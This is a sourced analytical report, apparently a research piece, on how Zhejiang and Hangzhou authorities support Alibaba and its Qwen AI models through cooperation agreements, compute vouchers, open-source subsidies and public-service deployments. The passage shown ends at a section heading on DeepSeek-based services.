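# How Zhejiang and Hangzhou authorities support and use Alibaba and its Qwen AI models

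## Alibaba, its home governments and the agreements between them

Alibaba Group is a Chinese e-commerce and technology company with its headquarters in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang, a wealthy province on China's east coast. Its cloud computing subsidiary, Alibaba Cloud, develops Qwen, a family of large AI models. The Zhejiang provincial government and the Hangzhou city government both treat Alibaba as a local company. The provincial government sets policy and targets for the whole province. The city government ranks one level below it and runs its own budget, subsidy schemes and agencies. Since 2013, one or the other has repeatedly signed public agreements with Alibaba. These agreements are the most visible part of the relationship, but the governments also subsidize computing power and run public services on Alibaba's technology.

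Hangzhou's districts, including Yuhang, where Alibaba Cloud has its campus, rank below the city, and national ministries and regulators rank above the province. The national bodies hold the powers that have hurt Alibaba most, over competition and finance. At each level, the secretary of the Communist Party committee outranks the governor or mayor, so a Party secretary's words at a signing carry more weight than a foreign reader might expect. The provincial Department of Economy and Information Technology handles most day-to-day industrial AI policy, and Hangzhou has a similar bureau.

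Alibaba opened its cloud business in September 2009, and it is now the largest in China. The business rents out computing power and sells access to Qwen, so a public programme to expand AI use can benefit Alibaba both as the maker of a model and as the owner of the machines that run it.

Ant Group, which runs the payment service Alipay, is a separate company. Alibaba owns a third of it and took 2.7 billion yuan ($381 million) of profit from that stake in one quarter, as Bloomberg reported in *Jack Ma-Backed Ant's Profit Grew 10% After AI, Global Expansion* (2025). Ant has its own AI models and signs its own agreements with the city, but official pages don't always distinguish the two companies. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou, Alibaba to deepen cooperation on digital economy* (2023) is about an agreement that the city signed with Ant on 16 May 2023. Hangzhou agreed to help Ant build a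 platform for digital trade and financial services, and they planned to work together on the Asian Games, which the city was about to host. The announced terms contain nothing about Qwen.

### Qwen from 2023 to late 2026

Alibaba announced its first Qwen model, called Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese, in April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By July the model powered Tongyi Tingwu, a meeting assistant that summarises audio and video, and Alibaba planned to build it into its other businesses, according to w.media's *Alibaba Backed by Home Province to Develop AI* (2023).

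In August 2023 Alibaba began to release some Qwen models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) and run the model on their own machines. It released the Qwen3 models this way in April 2025, but offered Qwen3-Max, a much larger model that followed in September, only through its own services. A hospital or county office in Zhejiang can run an open-weight Qwen model without paying Alibaba, so a public body that reportedly "uses Qwen" may not have a contract with the company.

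Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy*, issued on 22 September 2026 at the company's annual conference in Hangzhou, describes the Qwen family in late 2026. Qwen 4 was then in training, and Alibaba expects the later Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5 series to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The existing Qwen3.8-Max had spent a month improving its own training in fully automated runs, in which it designed the process, checked data, ran experiments and diagnosed errors. After 33 cycles, its score on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis rose from 40 to 45. The company also announced a new AI chip, the Zhenwu V900, for mass production in early 2027, and set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity worldwide by 2032. Plans on that scale depend on land, electricity and permits, which governments control.

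### The city's agreements, 2013 to 2020

Hangzhou and Alibaba signed their first strategic cooperation agreement in 2013. Global Times' *Hangzhou signs strategic deal with Alibaba* (2023) describes it in one sentence as the start of "in-depth cooperation" between the two, and does not give its signatories or terms.

On 12 September 2019, Hangzhou and Alibaba agreed to work together in five areas: digital infrastructure, digital technology innovation, the digital transformation of manufacturing, digital financial services, and digital city construction. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou deepens digital economy ties with Alibaba* records a separate pledge that the city would support Alibaba's research and development in cloud computing, big data and AI, and that Alibaba would use its technology to help Hangzhou take the national lead in the digital economy. The city's promise to support Alibaba's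 AI work thus came more than three years before Qwen existed. Zhou Jiangyong, then the city's Party chief, and Zhang Yong (Daniel Zhang), then Alibaba's chief executive, both spoke about the deal. The city's account gives no sum of money, no timetable, and no consequence for either side if it does nothing.

Three more agreements followed in 2020, at different levels and with different partners. Yuhang district's governor, Chen Rugen, signed the first with Tao Xuefei, an Alibaba vice-president, on 6 March, after a district delegation had toured the company's campus and asked what it needed to grow. The Hangzhou government's *Yuhang signs agreement with Alibaba to strengthen cooperation* (2020) traces the district's dealings with the company back to a "comprehensive strategic partnership" in 2016, followed by a memorandum in 2017.

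On 12 June the city itself signed another agreement with Alibaba, on digital governance, meaning the use of data and software to run public services and regulate business. The two sides named infrastructure, consumption, manufacturing, e-commerce and healthcare as fields for shared platforms and key projects. The Hangzhou government's *Alibaba adds fuel to Hangzhou's bid for digital governance* (2020) also indicates what the city had at stake, reporting that the digital economy made up 24.2 percent of its output in the first quarter of that year and that its core digital industries had grown by 6.1 percent during the epidemic. In October the city signed an agreement with Ant.

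### The crackdown and the agreements of 2023

In late October 2020, Jack Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba and founder of Ant, publicly criticised China's financial regulators, who halted Ant's share listing within days. A national campaign against large online platform companies followed, and Alibaba was its most prominent target. In April 2021 the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platforms. The central authorities made these decisions, and no agreement with Hangzhou could protect the company from them.

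Officials' tone toward platform companies changed at the end of 2022, first in Beijing. At a national economic planning meeting in December, officials encouraged these companies to "fully display their talent" in growth, jobs and international competition. Two days after the meeting ended, Yi Lianhong, the newly appointed Party secretary of Zhejiang, visited Alibaba. Yi asked the company to lead in innovation and to be "a model student of normative development", and stressed that capital investment and expansion had to stay under regulation.

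Hangzhou signed its next agreement with Alibaba three weeks later, on 10 January 2023. Liu Jie, by then the city's Party chief, called the company's contribution to the city "irreplaceable" and promised that the government would "unswervingly" support its healthy development, as Caixin reported in *Alibaba Signs Cooperation Agreement With Hangzhou Government* (2023). Feng reported in *Warmer winds blow as Alibaba’s hometown government pledges unswerving support* that Liu also praised Alibaba's courage in facing its problems during the "rectification campaign", and interpreted the event as a sign that regulatory pressure was returning to normal. Feng was writing for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, but Reuters' *Alibaba signs cooperation agreement with authorities in China's Hangzhou* (2023) described the same easing of pressure. Observers whom Global Times consulted did not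 consider it a shift of policy, since ordinary regulation would continue alongside the support.

The public record suggests that the January agreement was mainly a political signal, and a valuable one for a company that had spent two years under pressure. The official Zhejiang Daily reported that the authorities had drawn up "specific measures" for the platform economy. Global Times and Reuters repeated the phrase without listing any measures or a budget.

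Lower levels of government soon followed. In February, Yuhang signed a new agreement with Alibaba to speed up the expansion of its headquarters and cooperate in ten other areas, including scientific research. The headquarters expansion is one of the few commitments with a completion date. According to *Alibaba, Hangzhou District Ink Deal to Hasten Global HQ Completion, Grow Ties* (Xu, 2023), construction was due to finish by the end of the year. It was already in its fifth and last stage, so the date probably reflected construction progress more than the agreement.

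In March the Hangzhou Market Supervision Bureau, which regulates Alibaba and other online trade in the city, signed a cooperation agreement with the company. The bureau's director, Ma Chengrong, offered support for Alibaba's business expansion and better regulatory services, and hoped in return for progress on intellectual property and consumer rights. Global Times' *Hangzhou market regulator signs new cooperation deal with Alibaba* (2023) presents the deal as part of a series of events that began with Yi's visit and included the January agreement.

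Zhejiang province signed an agreement with Alibaba on 5 July 2023, the first of these agreements since the launch of Qwen. The province promised to improve the business environment for platform companies and encourage innovation in areas including AI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Gets Home-Province Backing for AI, Digital Economy Plans* (2023), which drew on a report in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times. Zhang signed for Alibaba and said the company would use its technology to help build the province into a world-class cluster for the digital economy. Bloomberg reported that Zhejiang also expressed support for qualified technology companies that want to list their shares in China or abroad. This was relevant to Alibaba, whose affiliate had lost its listing in 2020 and which had announced in March that it would split into six units. The report again included no sum or deadline.

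On the same day, the national market regulator, which had fined Alibaba in 2021, signed a separate agreement with the provincial government on the platform economy as a whole. Under it, Zhejiang would take the lead in trying out new rules, policies and ways of supervising platforms. w.media confused the two agreements when it wrote that the regulator had backed Zhejiang's endorsement of Alibaba. Bloomberg correctly reported that the backing for Alibaba came from the province, though the timing suggested that Beijing did not object.

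Both deals coincided with a provincial conference for about 100 platform companies, including Alibaba and the games and music company NetEase, at which Zhejiang issued a policy document for the sector. Longport's *关乎平台经济,浙江省有大动作!* (2023) reproduces it in translation. On AI, the province said it would promote computing infrastructure, improve the layout of AI computing platforms and support platform companies that set up laboratories and research centres. Not all of the support is new. The tax deduction for research spending, for example, is to apply "in accordance with laws and regulations", so companies would receive what the law already allowed. The document also provides for "yellow light" warnings to companies that expand too freely across industries and for close supervision of their financial arms. Its goals for 2027 are qualitative, such as a "more dynamic innovation system", so progress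 towards them would be hard to measure.

### The 2025 agreements

Zhejiang signed another agreement in March 2025, this time with both Alibaba and Ant. Liu Jie, who had overseen Hangzhou's embrace of Alibaba in 2023 and had since become governor of Zhejiang, witnessed the signing with Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai and Ant chairman Jing Xiandong. The parties agreed to promote the healthy development of the platform economy, to cooperate "in artificial intelligence and other fields", and to help narrow the province's "three gaps" (between regions, between city and countryside, and between incomes). Yicai Global's *The Evening News of the Science and Technology Innovation Board* (2025) reported no money, deadline or named project.

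The 2025 agreement was made at a higher level than Hangzhou's 2019 pledge but is, if anything, less detailed. In 2019 the city had said it would support Alibaba's own research. The report of the 2025 agreement singles out only one field by name, AI, but neither that report nor those on the July 2023 agreement list Qwen among the terms.

### What such an agreement does

A strategic cooperation agreement is a signed statement of joint aims, usually with no published budget or enforceable duties. Lower-level officials learn from it that the leadership wants the company helped, and departments can develop projects from the subjects it lists. The district and bureau agreements of early 2023 seem to have come about this way, although Yuhang had been signing agreements with Alibaba since 2016 and might well have signed another anyway.

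It is hard to tell whether the agreements caused most of the results credited to them. For example, the city credits the October 2020 agreement with bringing Ant's global headquarters to Hangzhou, but Ant had developed in Hangzhou and was already based there. The city's press notice doesn't show what Ant would have done without the agreement.

Agreements of this kind are also too common to reveal much about any one relationship. SHEITC's *Shanghai Municipal Government signed a strategic cooperation agreement with Alibaba Group* (2020), a notice from Shanghai's economy and information commission, records that the city signed with Alibaba and Ant on 9 October 2020, the same month in which Hangzhou signed with Ant. Guangdong, the home province of Alibaba's rival Tencent, signed with Alibaba on 13 August 2026. Yicai's *广东与阿里巴巴集团签署合作协议* (2026) lists computing infrastructure, the chip industry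 and AI development as the first three fields of that agreement, which makes it more closely related to building models than anything reported from Zhejiang in 2025.

Zhejiang also signs agreements with companies other than Alibaba. In June 2026 it signed one with the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation that covers AI in space and commercial spaceflight. A vice-governor and a deputy general manager signed it while Liu Jie and the group's chairman watched, according to the Zhejiang Online reporter 陆 (2026), in *省政府与航天科技集团签署深化战略合作框架协议 刘捷见证签约*. Companies also sign such agreements with each other. Eastmoney's *浙江通服与阿里云达成战略合作* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Alibaba Cloud and a Zhejiang telecoms services group agreed to cooperate on AI computing centres and on selling model use by the token (the small unit of text by which providers charge). That agreement is commercial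 and not an act of the provincial government, although the company has "Zhejiang" in its name.

The Macao government signed a framework agreement with Alibaba on 4 August 2017 for cloud computing and big data projects, running from 2017 to 2021. It also awarded Alibaba the contract without a tender, and publicly defended that choice as lawful in *Developing Macao as a smart city to optimise services to the public*. Outsiders can use the term and the contract to check what the government bought, for how long, and whether Alibaba delivered. For Zhejiang and Hangzhou, that kind of evidence has to come from subsidy rules, budgets and procurement records instead.

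## Subsidies, computing power and open-source support

A government can subsidize Alibaba directly, for example by covering part of the cost of training a model. It can also do so indirectly, by refunding part of what other firms spend on computing power and AI models, some of which they buy from Alibaba Cloud. Zhejiang and Hangzhou have published rules for both kinds of subsidy, but local reports name only small companies as recipients.

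### The policy documents

The Hangzhou government set out its main AI subsidies in July 2024 in *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), which took effect that August and was due to run until the end of 2027. The Zhejiang Provincial People's Government followed in May 2025 with *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), numbered Zhezhengfa 2025 No. 10. It also runs through 2027, according to The Star's *Alibaba and DeepSeek’s home province launches AI spending spree*. The province leaves much of the spending to local governments. It supports vouchers in "places with conditions", which in practice means cities and counties that can afford them. A draft of the province's 2025 economic policy, *关于推动经济高质量发展的若干政策（2025年版）*, promised "some support" from the provincial budget for such vouchers but gave no figure.

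In April 2025 Hangzhou circulated a draft plan for comment, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）*, which mentions Qwen by name, unlike the 2024 measures. The city proposed to build a leading open-source community on ModelScope, an online platform for sharing AI models, and to develop tools, datasets and applications around the open models of Qwen and DeepSeek, another Hangzhou AI developer. The draft would also have repealed the 2024 measures but kept most of their subsidies.

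The city released the final plan on 4 June. It kept the draft's goals of two world-class foundation models, more than 25 industry models and a group of AI funds totalling 100 billion yuan, and it gave a target for computing power, which the draft had shown only as asterisks. It also kept grants of up to 50 million yuan, according to *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025), a summary on the city's English-language website. The summary does not mention Qwen or ModelScope, so it does not show whether the final text still names them.

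### How a compute voucher works

Under the 2024 measures, the city and its districts refund part of the cost when a firm contracts with an eligible supplier for AI computing power. The refund is up to 30 percent if the computing runs on Chinese-made hardware, or if the firm is building services or agents on a foundation model registered with the national internet regulator. Otherwise it is up to 20 percent. A firm can claim at most 8 million yuan a year, although the city may relax this cap for companies that make multimodal foundation models (which handle images or sound as well as text).

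A firm with a 10 million yuan contract at the higher rate can therefore get back up to 3 million yuan. The refund reaches its 8 million yuan cap when the contract is worth about 26.7 million yuan, so a firm with a 40 million yuan contract gets back at most 20 percent. The city budgets 250 million yuan a year for these vouchers, which would subsidize about 833 million yuan of contracts if every claim were at 30 percent. Thirty-one firms claiming the maximum would use up nearly all of the budget.

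The budget was only 50 million yuan in 2023, according to 祝 and 郑 (2026) in *涌金楼丨这笔token账，杭州出手了*. The June 2025 plan kept it at 250 million yuan a year, since *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) gives the total as 1 billion yuan over four years. (The English-language summary gives 10 billion, apparently by mistake.) The plan did make the refunds more generous by letting firms combine the city's voucher with a national one.

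| Policy | Refund on computing power | Yearly cap per firm | Refund on model services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, July 2024 | Up to 30% (20% for some hardware) | 8 million yuan | No separate voucher |
| Hangzhou draft, April 2025 | Up to 45% with national voucher (25% for foreign hardware) | 8 million yuan | Up to 45% with national voucher |
| Zhejiang, May 2025 | Up to 30% (10% for foreign hardware) | 8 million yuan | Up to 30%, at most 5 million yuan |
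| Hangzhou final plan, June 2025 | Up to 60% combined | Not in the city's summary | Not in the city's summary |

It is unclear how much of the budget firms have used. In March 2025 Hangzhou launched a public platform that matches buyers and sellers of computing power and handles vouchers (Jiemian, *Hangzhou unveils first AI and cloud computing resource platform*). By June 2026 trades on it had passed 200 million yuan (杨, 2026, *浙江聚力打造人工智能创新发展高地 让AI加速跑进千行百业*). A 30 percent refund on all those trades would come to about 60 million yuan, a quarter of one year's budget. Firms can also claim for computing power they buy elsewhere, so the total may be higher.

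### Whether the money reaches Alibaba Cloud

Under the 2024 measures, suppliers can be either computing centres that fit the city's plan or "partners" in its matching system. The measures do not name Alibaba Cloud or list any partners. People's Daily's *算力超市，让用户省钱又省心* (2026) reports that the city's platform had 25 partners by December 2026, but does not list them either. These documents therefore do not establish that Alibaba Cloud takes part, though it would be surprising if China's largest cloud provider were missing from a scheme in its home city.

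In March 2026 Binjiang, a district of Hangzhou, set up a "Token zone" with Alibaba Cloud for one-person companies and other small AI start-ups, and it covers 60 percent of their computing costs. Firms on the district's list do not have to apply, and they receive the subsidy as a voucher in their Alibaba Cloud account, according to *算力补贴“无感”到账，AI创业“轻装”上阵* (孟, 肖 and 涂, 2026). One recipient, an eight-person company that makes AI video software, spends almost 90 percent of its operating costs on computing. Another, which drafts bidding documents, received a first voucher of a little over 20,000 yuan in October.

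Credit in an Alibaba Cloud account presumably has to be spent there, so this money becomes revenue for Alibaba. It is unclear how much of that revenue is new, because the video company would have had to buy computing power from someone, and some of Binjiang's start-ups were probably Alibaba Cloud customers already. Alibaba's position in the scheme may weaken, since firms asked for a wider choice of models and the district now plans to add more.

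The city has also promoted an Alibaba product directly. Since 20 September 2026, its talent service centre and Alibaba have handed out prepaid cards for Qianwen Office, an AI agent for office work that carries Qwen's Chinese name, in 35 start-up parks for students and recent graduates. Each card holds 10,000 points, worth about 500 yuan, according to *别人发月饼，杭州送算力！35个大学生创业园 发放千问办公Token卡* (沈, 2026). The announcements don't state how many cards there are or how the cost is split, so Alibaba may be donating the points as marketing.

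Model vouchers could help Alibaba elsewhere in the province. Wenzhou, in southern Zhejiang, implemented the provincial measures in August 2025 through 温州市人民政府办公室's *温州市加快人工智能创新发展的若干政策举措（2025—2027年）* (2025). Its model voucher refunds up to 30 percent of what a company, university or research institute pays to use another firm's model, whether through a cloud platform or on its own machines. Paid access to Qwen through Alibaba Cloud fits that description, as does a contract to install an open-weight Qwen model on a factory's own servers, though the payment for installation might go to a local software firm and Alibaba might receive nothing. Wenzhou caps its compute vouchers at 500,000 yuan a year, one-sixteenth of Hangzhou's limit.

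Alibaba may be able to claim vouchers as a buyer, because it makes foundation models, for which Hangzhou may relax the cap, and the 2024 measures do not exclude purchases from a related company. A development zone in Beijing does exclude such purchases. 北京经济技术开发区's *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* requires applicants to rent from a supplier with which they have no affiliation, and Hangzhou may have a similar condition in its application rules. Much of Qwen's training may also run on Alibaba Cloud's own machines, with no outside contract that the city could refund.

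### Grants, loans and Alibaba's own spending

The largest direct payment open to a model developer is the training grant. Under the April 2025 draft, Hangzhou would refund part of the cost of training a foundation model, up to 50 million yuan. The developer must own the core technology and have registered the model, and an independent evaluator must have rated its performance as internationally leading. Qwen seems a natural candidate. The draft names two models, Qwen and DeepSeek's, and sets a goal of two world-class foundation models, though it does not say that these are the two. Neither the draft nor the city's summary of the final plan reports a grant to Alibaba.

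Smaller sums are available for infrastructure and open-source work. A firm that builds a computing centre within the city's plan, with a total investment of at least 50 million yuan, can have its loan interest rate cut by up to 1.5 percentage points. The subsidy is capped at half of the interest and at 10 million yuan a year. The 2024 measures also give up to ten companies 200,000 to 1 million yuan each for open models that do well in downloads, performance rankings and contributions to the community.

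These amounts are tiny next to Alibaba's own investment. In February 2025 the company said it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion yuan a year, and it later indicated that it would spend more. The maximum training grant equals 0.04 percent of a year's spending, and Hangzhou's entire voucher budget equals 0.2 percent. Subsidies of this size will not determine whether Alibaba builds a data centre or trains another Qwen model.

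The vouchers can matter to Alibaba's customers. Xihu district has paid small and medium-sized firms 16.6 million yuan in compute subsidies since 2024, in 75 awards, according to Hangzhou Daily's *“算力券”“模型券”精准滴灌* (2026). The awards averaged about 220,000 yuan, and one company with an AI weather model received 1.47 million. A refund this size can decide which cloud provider a start-up tries first, and switching later takes work. Any value the vouchers have for Alibaba probably comes from the customers they bring in.

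The districts may spend more on Alibaba than the city's AI rules suggest. Yuhang district and Alibaba jointly built Moyu Space, a 65,000-square-metre site that housed about 120 companies and 200 one-person firms by June 2026. 王 (2026), in *中国（杭州）人工智能小镇澎湃“AI第一城”核心动能*, reported that the zone around it, Future Sci-Tech City, paid out more than 1.8 billion yuan in industry support in 2025. That is seven times the city's voucher budget, but it covers all industry support, so it does not show how much Alibaba received, if anything.

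### Where the computing centres can go

Permission to build can matter more to a data-centre company than a subsidy. The provincial measures in principle prohibit building large or very large computing centres outside the national hubs. They also tell local governments and state-owned enterprises not to invest in small ones. If a project breaks the national rules or the provincial plan, it cannot receive subsidies, and officials are not allowed to process its filing, evaluation or network access.

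The hubs belong to a national programme called "East Data, West Computing", which directs new data centres to eight regions, many of them inland, such as Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. In 2025 these regions received more than 80 percent of China's new computing capacity, according to 赵 (2026), in *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二*.

In response, Hangzhou plans to secure computing capacity elsewhere. The April 2025 draft proposed computing "enclaves" for training foundation models, located in the national hubs and connected to Hangzhou by fast optical links. In October 2026 the standing committee of the city's legislature reviewed a draft regulation that would write the enclaves and a public platform for allocating computing power into local law (Hangzhou Daily, *一张“网”连算力 一盘“棋”布场景*, 2026). The reported clause does not specify the enclaves' location, capacity or operator.

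Alibaba has also agreed to build on a large scale in Shanghai, so being the company's home city evidently does not give Hangzhou first claim on its data centres. In March 2026 Jinshan, a district on Shanghai's southern edge, signed a strategic cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud to speed up work on a very large computing centre that will run on Alibaba's own Zhenwu chips. Shanghai had listed Jinshan as a priority area for AI computing a year earlier, in SHEITC's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025). Jinshan's agreement is more concrete than the ones Alibaba signed with Zhejiang and Hangzhou, since it concerns a particular facility and chip. Shanghai also offers larger subsidies. In July 2025 it announced 600 million yuan in compute vouchers and 300 million in model vouchers, in SHEITC's *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025).

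Hangzhou nevertheless planned to double its AI computing power from 25 to 50 EFLOPS during 2025, according to Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. All of China had about 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of that year, so Hangzhou's target was roughly 3 percent of the national total. Shanghai is aiming for 200 EFLOPS by 2027.

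It is uncertain whether Hangzhou reached 50 EFLOPS. Zhejiang Daily's *擦亮人工智能的“杭州辨识度”* (2026) reported in December 2026 that the city ranked second in the country for total computing power, but gave no EFLOPS figure or basis for the ranking. The AI zone in Yuhang had 27 EFLOPS by October 2026, and the city's public platform had access to more than 13. These figures can't be added together, because they may count some of the same machines and some of the platform's capacity is elsewhere. The target looks achievable on these numbers, though perhaps not by the original deadline. 新华社's *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (2026) reported that national capacity had grown to 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June.

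Jing Weirong, a deputy general manager at the company that runs Hangzhou's platform, told People's Daily that some AI computing centres use less than half of their capacity while businesses complain of shortages and high prices. If Jing is right, vouchers and better matching of small firms with unused capacity could help them more than another data centre. The platform sells computing power at 10 to 15 percent below market prices, before any voucher, and had served more than 130 small and medium-sized buyers by December 2026.

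### ModelScope

Alibaba and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started ModelScope (Moda in Chinese), according to *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice*, an article on the city's English-language website. The article does not identify ModelScope's legal owner. Officials usually call ModelScope a "community", which makes it sound more independent of Alibaba than it probably is. Xihu district partnered with Alibaba to support a building for ModelScope's developers.

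That building is the ModelScope Developer Center, which opened in November 2025 in Xihu's Zijingang Sci-Tech City. It offers shared offices, demonstrations and help for start-ups. *紫金港科技城* (丁, 吕 and 滕, 2026), a promotional page in Zhejiang Daily with pictures from the park's management, reports that the district supported Alibaba in building a 2,800-square-metre club for developers there. The page does not specify whether the support was money, land or something else.

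The district offers developers up to 10,000 square metres of public office space with desks at almost no cost, 50 places a year in a talent scheme that comes with rent subsidies, and grants of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan for student founders. By January 2026, more than 50 companies had signed up and more than 100 developers had moved in. The park's target was over 300 companies and developers by the end of the year.

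Xihu also recently paid 26.85 million yuan in compute vouchers for open-source AI communities, more than it had given small and medium-sized firms in compute subsidies since 2024. Hangzhou Daily did not report how much of this went to ModelScope, which shares the district with at least one other open-source community, Datawhale. The payment matches a proposal in the April 2025 draft for the city to fund open-source communities so they can give developers free computing power, data and model services. If ModelScope obtains that computing power from Alibaba Cloud, part of the subsidy goes back to Alibaba.

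The support is likely to continue. The city put open source first among the three main campaigns in its 2026 AI plan, and a city official promised to help open-source communities and foundations become more professionally run, according to 刘 (2026), in *2116亿元背后的“量”与“质”*. ModelScope grew from about 20 million users and 140,000 models around the start of 2026 to 33 million developers and 280,000 models by December. However, the 20 million users are spread worldwide and most have never used subsidized workspace in Hangzhou, so the growth is weak evidence that the local support worked.

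Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, such as Qwen3-Max, which partly weakens the case for this support. ModelScope benefits the public by offering models that anyone can download, and more than 1,000 organisations contribute to it, so a start-up in Hangzhou would still gain from the site if Alibaba never released another open model. Closed models are a bigger problem for the city's plan to build tools and applications around Qwen, because developers who want the strongest version may have to pay Alibaba for access and cannot run or modify it themselves.

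Closed models are a more serious problem for the training grant than for the open-source rewards, which at least depend on a company releasing something. The April 2025 draft would grant up to 50 million yuan without requiring the company to release the model's weights, so Hangzhou could help pay to train a Qwen model that only Alibaba controls.

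## Qwen and Alibaba Cloud in public services and industry

Hangzhou and Zhejiang ran public services on Alibaba's technology for years before Qwen existed. The best-known system is City Brain, which Alibaba Cloud began building for Hangzhou in 2016. It combines camera footage with other traffic data, detects accidents and congestion, and adjusts traffic lights. Reported improvements in traffic flow or speed during the early trials ranged from 3 to 15 percent, so it is hard to say how much the system helped. By 2018 it covered 420 kilometres of road and more than 1,300 traffic lights. Hangzhou launched a third version in 2025.

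Officials now use "city brain" as a general term for a city's data platform, and not all the money spent under that name goes to Alibaba. Binjiang district's platform was priced at 160.2 million yuan, according to the price schedule for *杭州城市大脑滨江平台项目*. The project number suggests a date of December 2020. Most of the leased hardware on the schedule is from H3C, a network equipment maker.

Alibaba has a more direct role in the province's two main government apps. Residents and businesses use Zheliban to find and apply for public services. Officials use Zhezhengding, which takes the "ding" in its name from Alibaba's workplace messaging app DingTalk, to message each other and receive instructions. Digital Zhejiang Technology Operations, founded in 2019, provides core technical support for both apps and helps run the platform through which departments share public data. Huanqiu's *山海灵聚,万象智启!数浙公司AI+系列产品正式发布*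 (2026) lists the company's investors as Alibaba and three provincial groups, for innovation, newspapers and broadcasting, but does not give the size of Alibaba's stake.

DingTalk also sought local government customers elsewhere. In 2020 it promised to spend 100 million yuan on digital systems for 100 Chinese counties, according to the Hangzhou government's *Alibaba's DingTalk to promote digitalized grassroots governance* (2020).

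Alibaba and Hangzhou Steel Group built a 15.8 billion yuan cloud data centre on the site of a closed steelworks. Its northern half, with room for 100,000 servers, opened in November 2022. Zhejiang Online's *杭钢阿里联手造“云”成功* (2022) lists smart-city projects, e-commerce, finance and logistics among the data centre's intended users.

### How existing contracts help a supplier's models

In late 2023, CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, forecast in its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* that AI models would become another service on government cloud platforms, alongside computing power and software.

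That would favour whichever company already runs the cloud. A district that keeps its business records on Alibaba Cloud, for example, could connect Qwen to them where they are, under existing security rules and perhaps the same contract. Another supplier would first need permission to reach the data, and then have to build and test the connection. The district may decide that a slightly better model isn't worth the extra work.

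Zhejiang's system for sharing models could make this advantage larger or smaller. According to *数字政府2.0* (2026), a presentation by Alibaba Cloud's South China team, the province provides foundation models centrally, and departments and local governments fine-tune and run them through an interface. In principle, local governments should not build duplicates, so a county office will probably use whatever the shared platform offers. But the model platform on the provincial government cloud offers DeepSeek and other outside models as well as Qwen, so an office that dislikes Qwen can switch without leaving the platform.

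Competition for government customers was also strong from the start. CAICT counted at least 56 Chinese companies whose large models were in government use by the end of 2023.

### Xixiaofu, a business assistant in Xihu district

The most detailed account of a Qwen deployment in Zhejiang is about Xixiaofu, an assistant that answers companies' questions about permits, subsidies and other services in Hangzhou's Xihu district. The district launched version 2.0 at the end of July 2024. Alibaba Cloud built it on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, twice as many as the version from about six months earlier. Users reach it by scanning a code with Zheliban, an app that businesses already had.

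*“AI+”引领政务服务新时代* (丁 and 方, 2024) describes how the district's system matches companies to policies. The district collected 30.6 million records on 176,000 businesses, covering areas such as tax, social insurance and intellectual property, and used them to give each business about 11 of 275 possible tags. It also broke 87 support policies down into more than 690 conditions. The system compares the tags with the conditions and can text a company when a new policy fits.

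For open questions, the assistant relies on material selected by officials. More than 100 staff from 47 public bodies worked as its "trainers". They gave it 1,695 documents, 2,784 common questions with answers, and details of 439 services.

Xu Xinjian, the Alibaba Cloud architect responsible for developing Xixiaofu, tested it with a question whose answer was not in any single document. Xu posed as a student entrepreneur who wanted to open a tea house in Xihu and asked which policies would apply. The assistant replied that the district had many policies for the tea industry and that Longwu Tea Town was promoting new kinds of tea drinks. It suggested opening the tea house there to take advantage of this, and retrieved contact details for the town, the investment promotion bureau and the agriculture bureau.

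The answer is useful but, as reported, leaves out how much support the student could get and whether a tea house would qualify. The student would have to call one of the offices to find out. One of the trainers said that every answer has a basis in the records. Staff check the material before it goes in, but the account does not describe anyone checking each answer before a company sees it.

Xixiaofu also forwards requests to officials. In July 2024, a company in Zijingang Sci-Tech City asked for help with financing. The system divided the request into parts and sent them to the responsible offices, and the park's management committee then recommended lenders. If an office is slow, the system sends a reminder, and a dissatisfied company can leave a bad review. These reviews cover how officials handle a request and may not reveal a wrong answer from the model.

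It is unclear how well any of this works. 丁 and 方 report no error rate, number of users or contract price. Their article ran as a full special page in Zhejiang Daily, with pictures from the district's reform office, and the newspaper's parent group co-invested with Alibaba in Digital Zhejiang. The project is probably also small commercially, since its reported computing capacity is 0.0025 EFLOPS, about one ten-thousandth of Hangzhou's capacity at the start of 2025.

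### Provincial offices and tourism

Zhezheng, an assistant for provincial leaders, answers questions about policy, the provincial economy and the progress of major projects. It uses Qwen, DeepSeek and other models on the provincial government cloud. Its knowledge base contains about 2,000 documents selected from more than 100,000 supplied by the province's General Office, and access levels vary by user. Alibaba Cloud also lists a Qwen model that drafts documents for the provincial policy research office, but reports no results for either system.

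On 26 June 2025 the provincial Department of Culture, Radio, Television and Tourism launched ZhejiangTravel, a platform for foreign visitors. It uses Qwen, DeepSeek and other models to plan routes, translate, and recommend sights and shops. A single code connects 12 systems, including border control, hotels, transport and tourist sites. Jiangnan Tourism Weekly's *AI织就智慧服务网，便利化改革重塑体验新范式* (2025) also says the platform makes visas, border clearance and hotel check-in at least 60 percent more efficient for tour groups. But the article appeared one week after the launch, so this figure is probably a forecast or from a small trial.

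Besides the Qwen model, Alibaba supplies the platform with live prices and travel content from Fliggy, its travel business, which the department might still need if it replaced Qwen with another model. The department also set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, Huawei and other companies.

### Services that use DeepSeek

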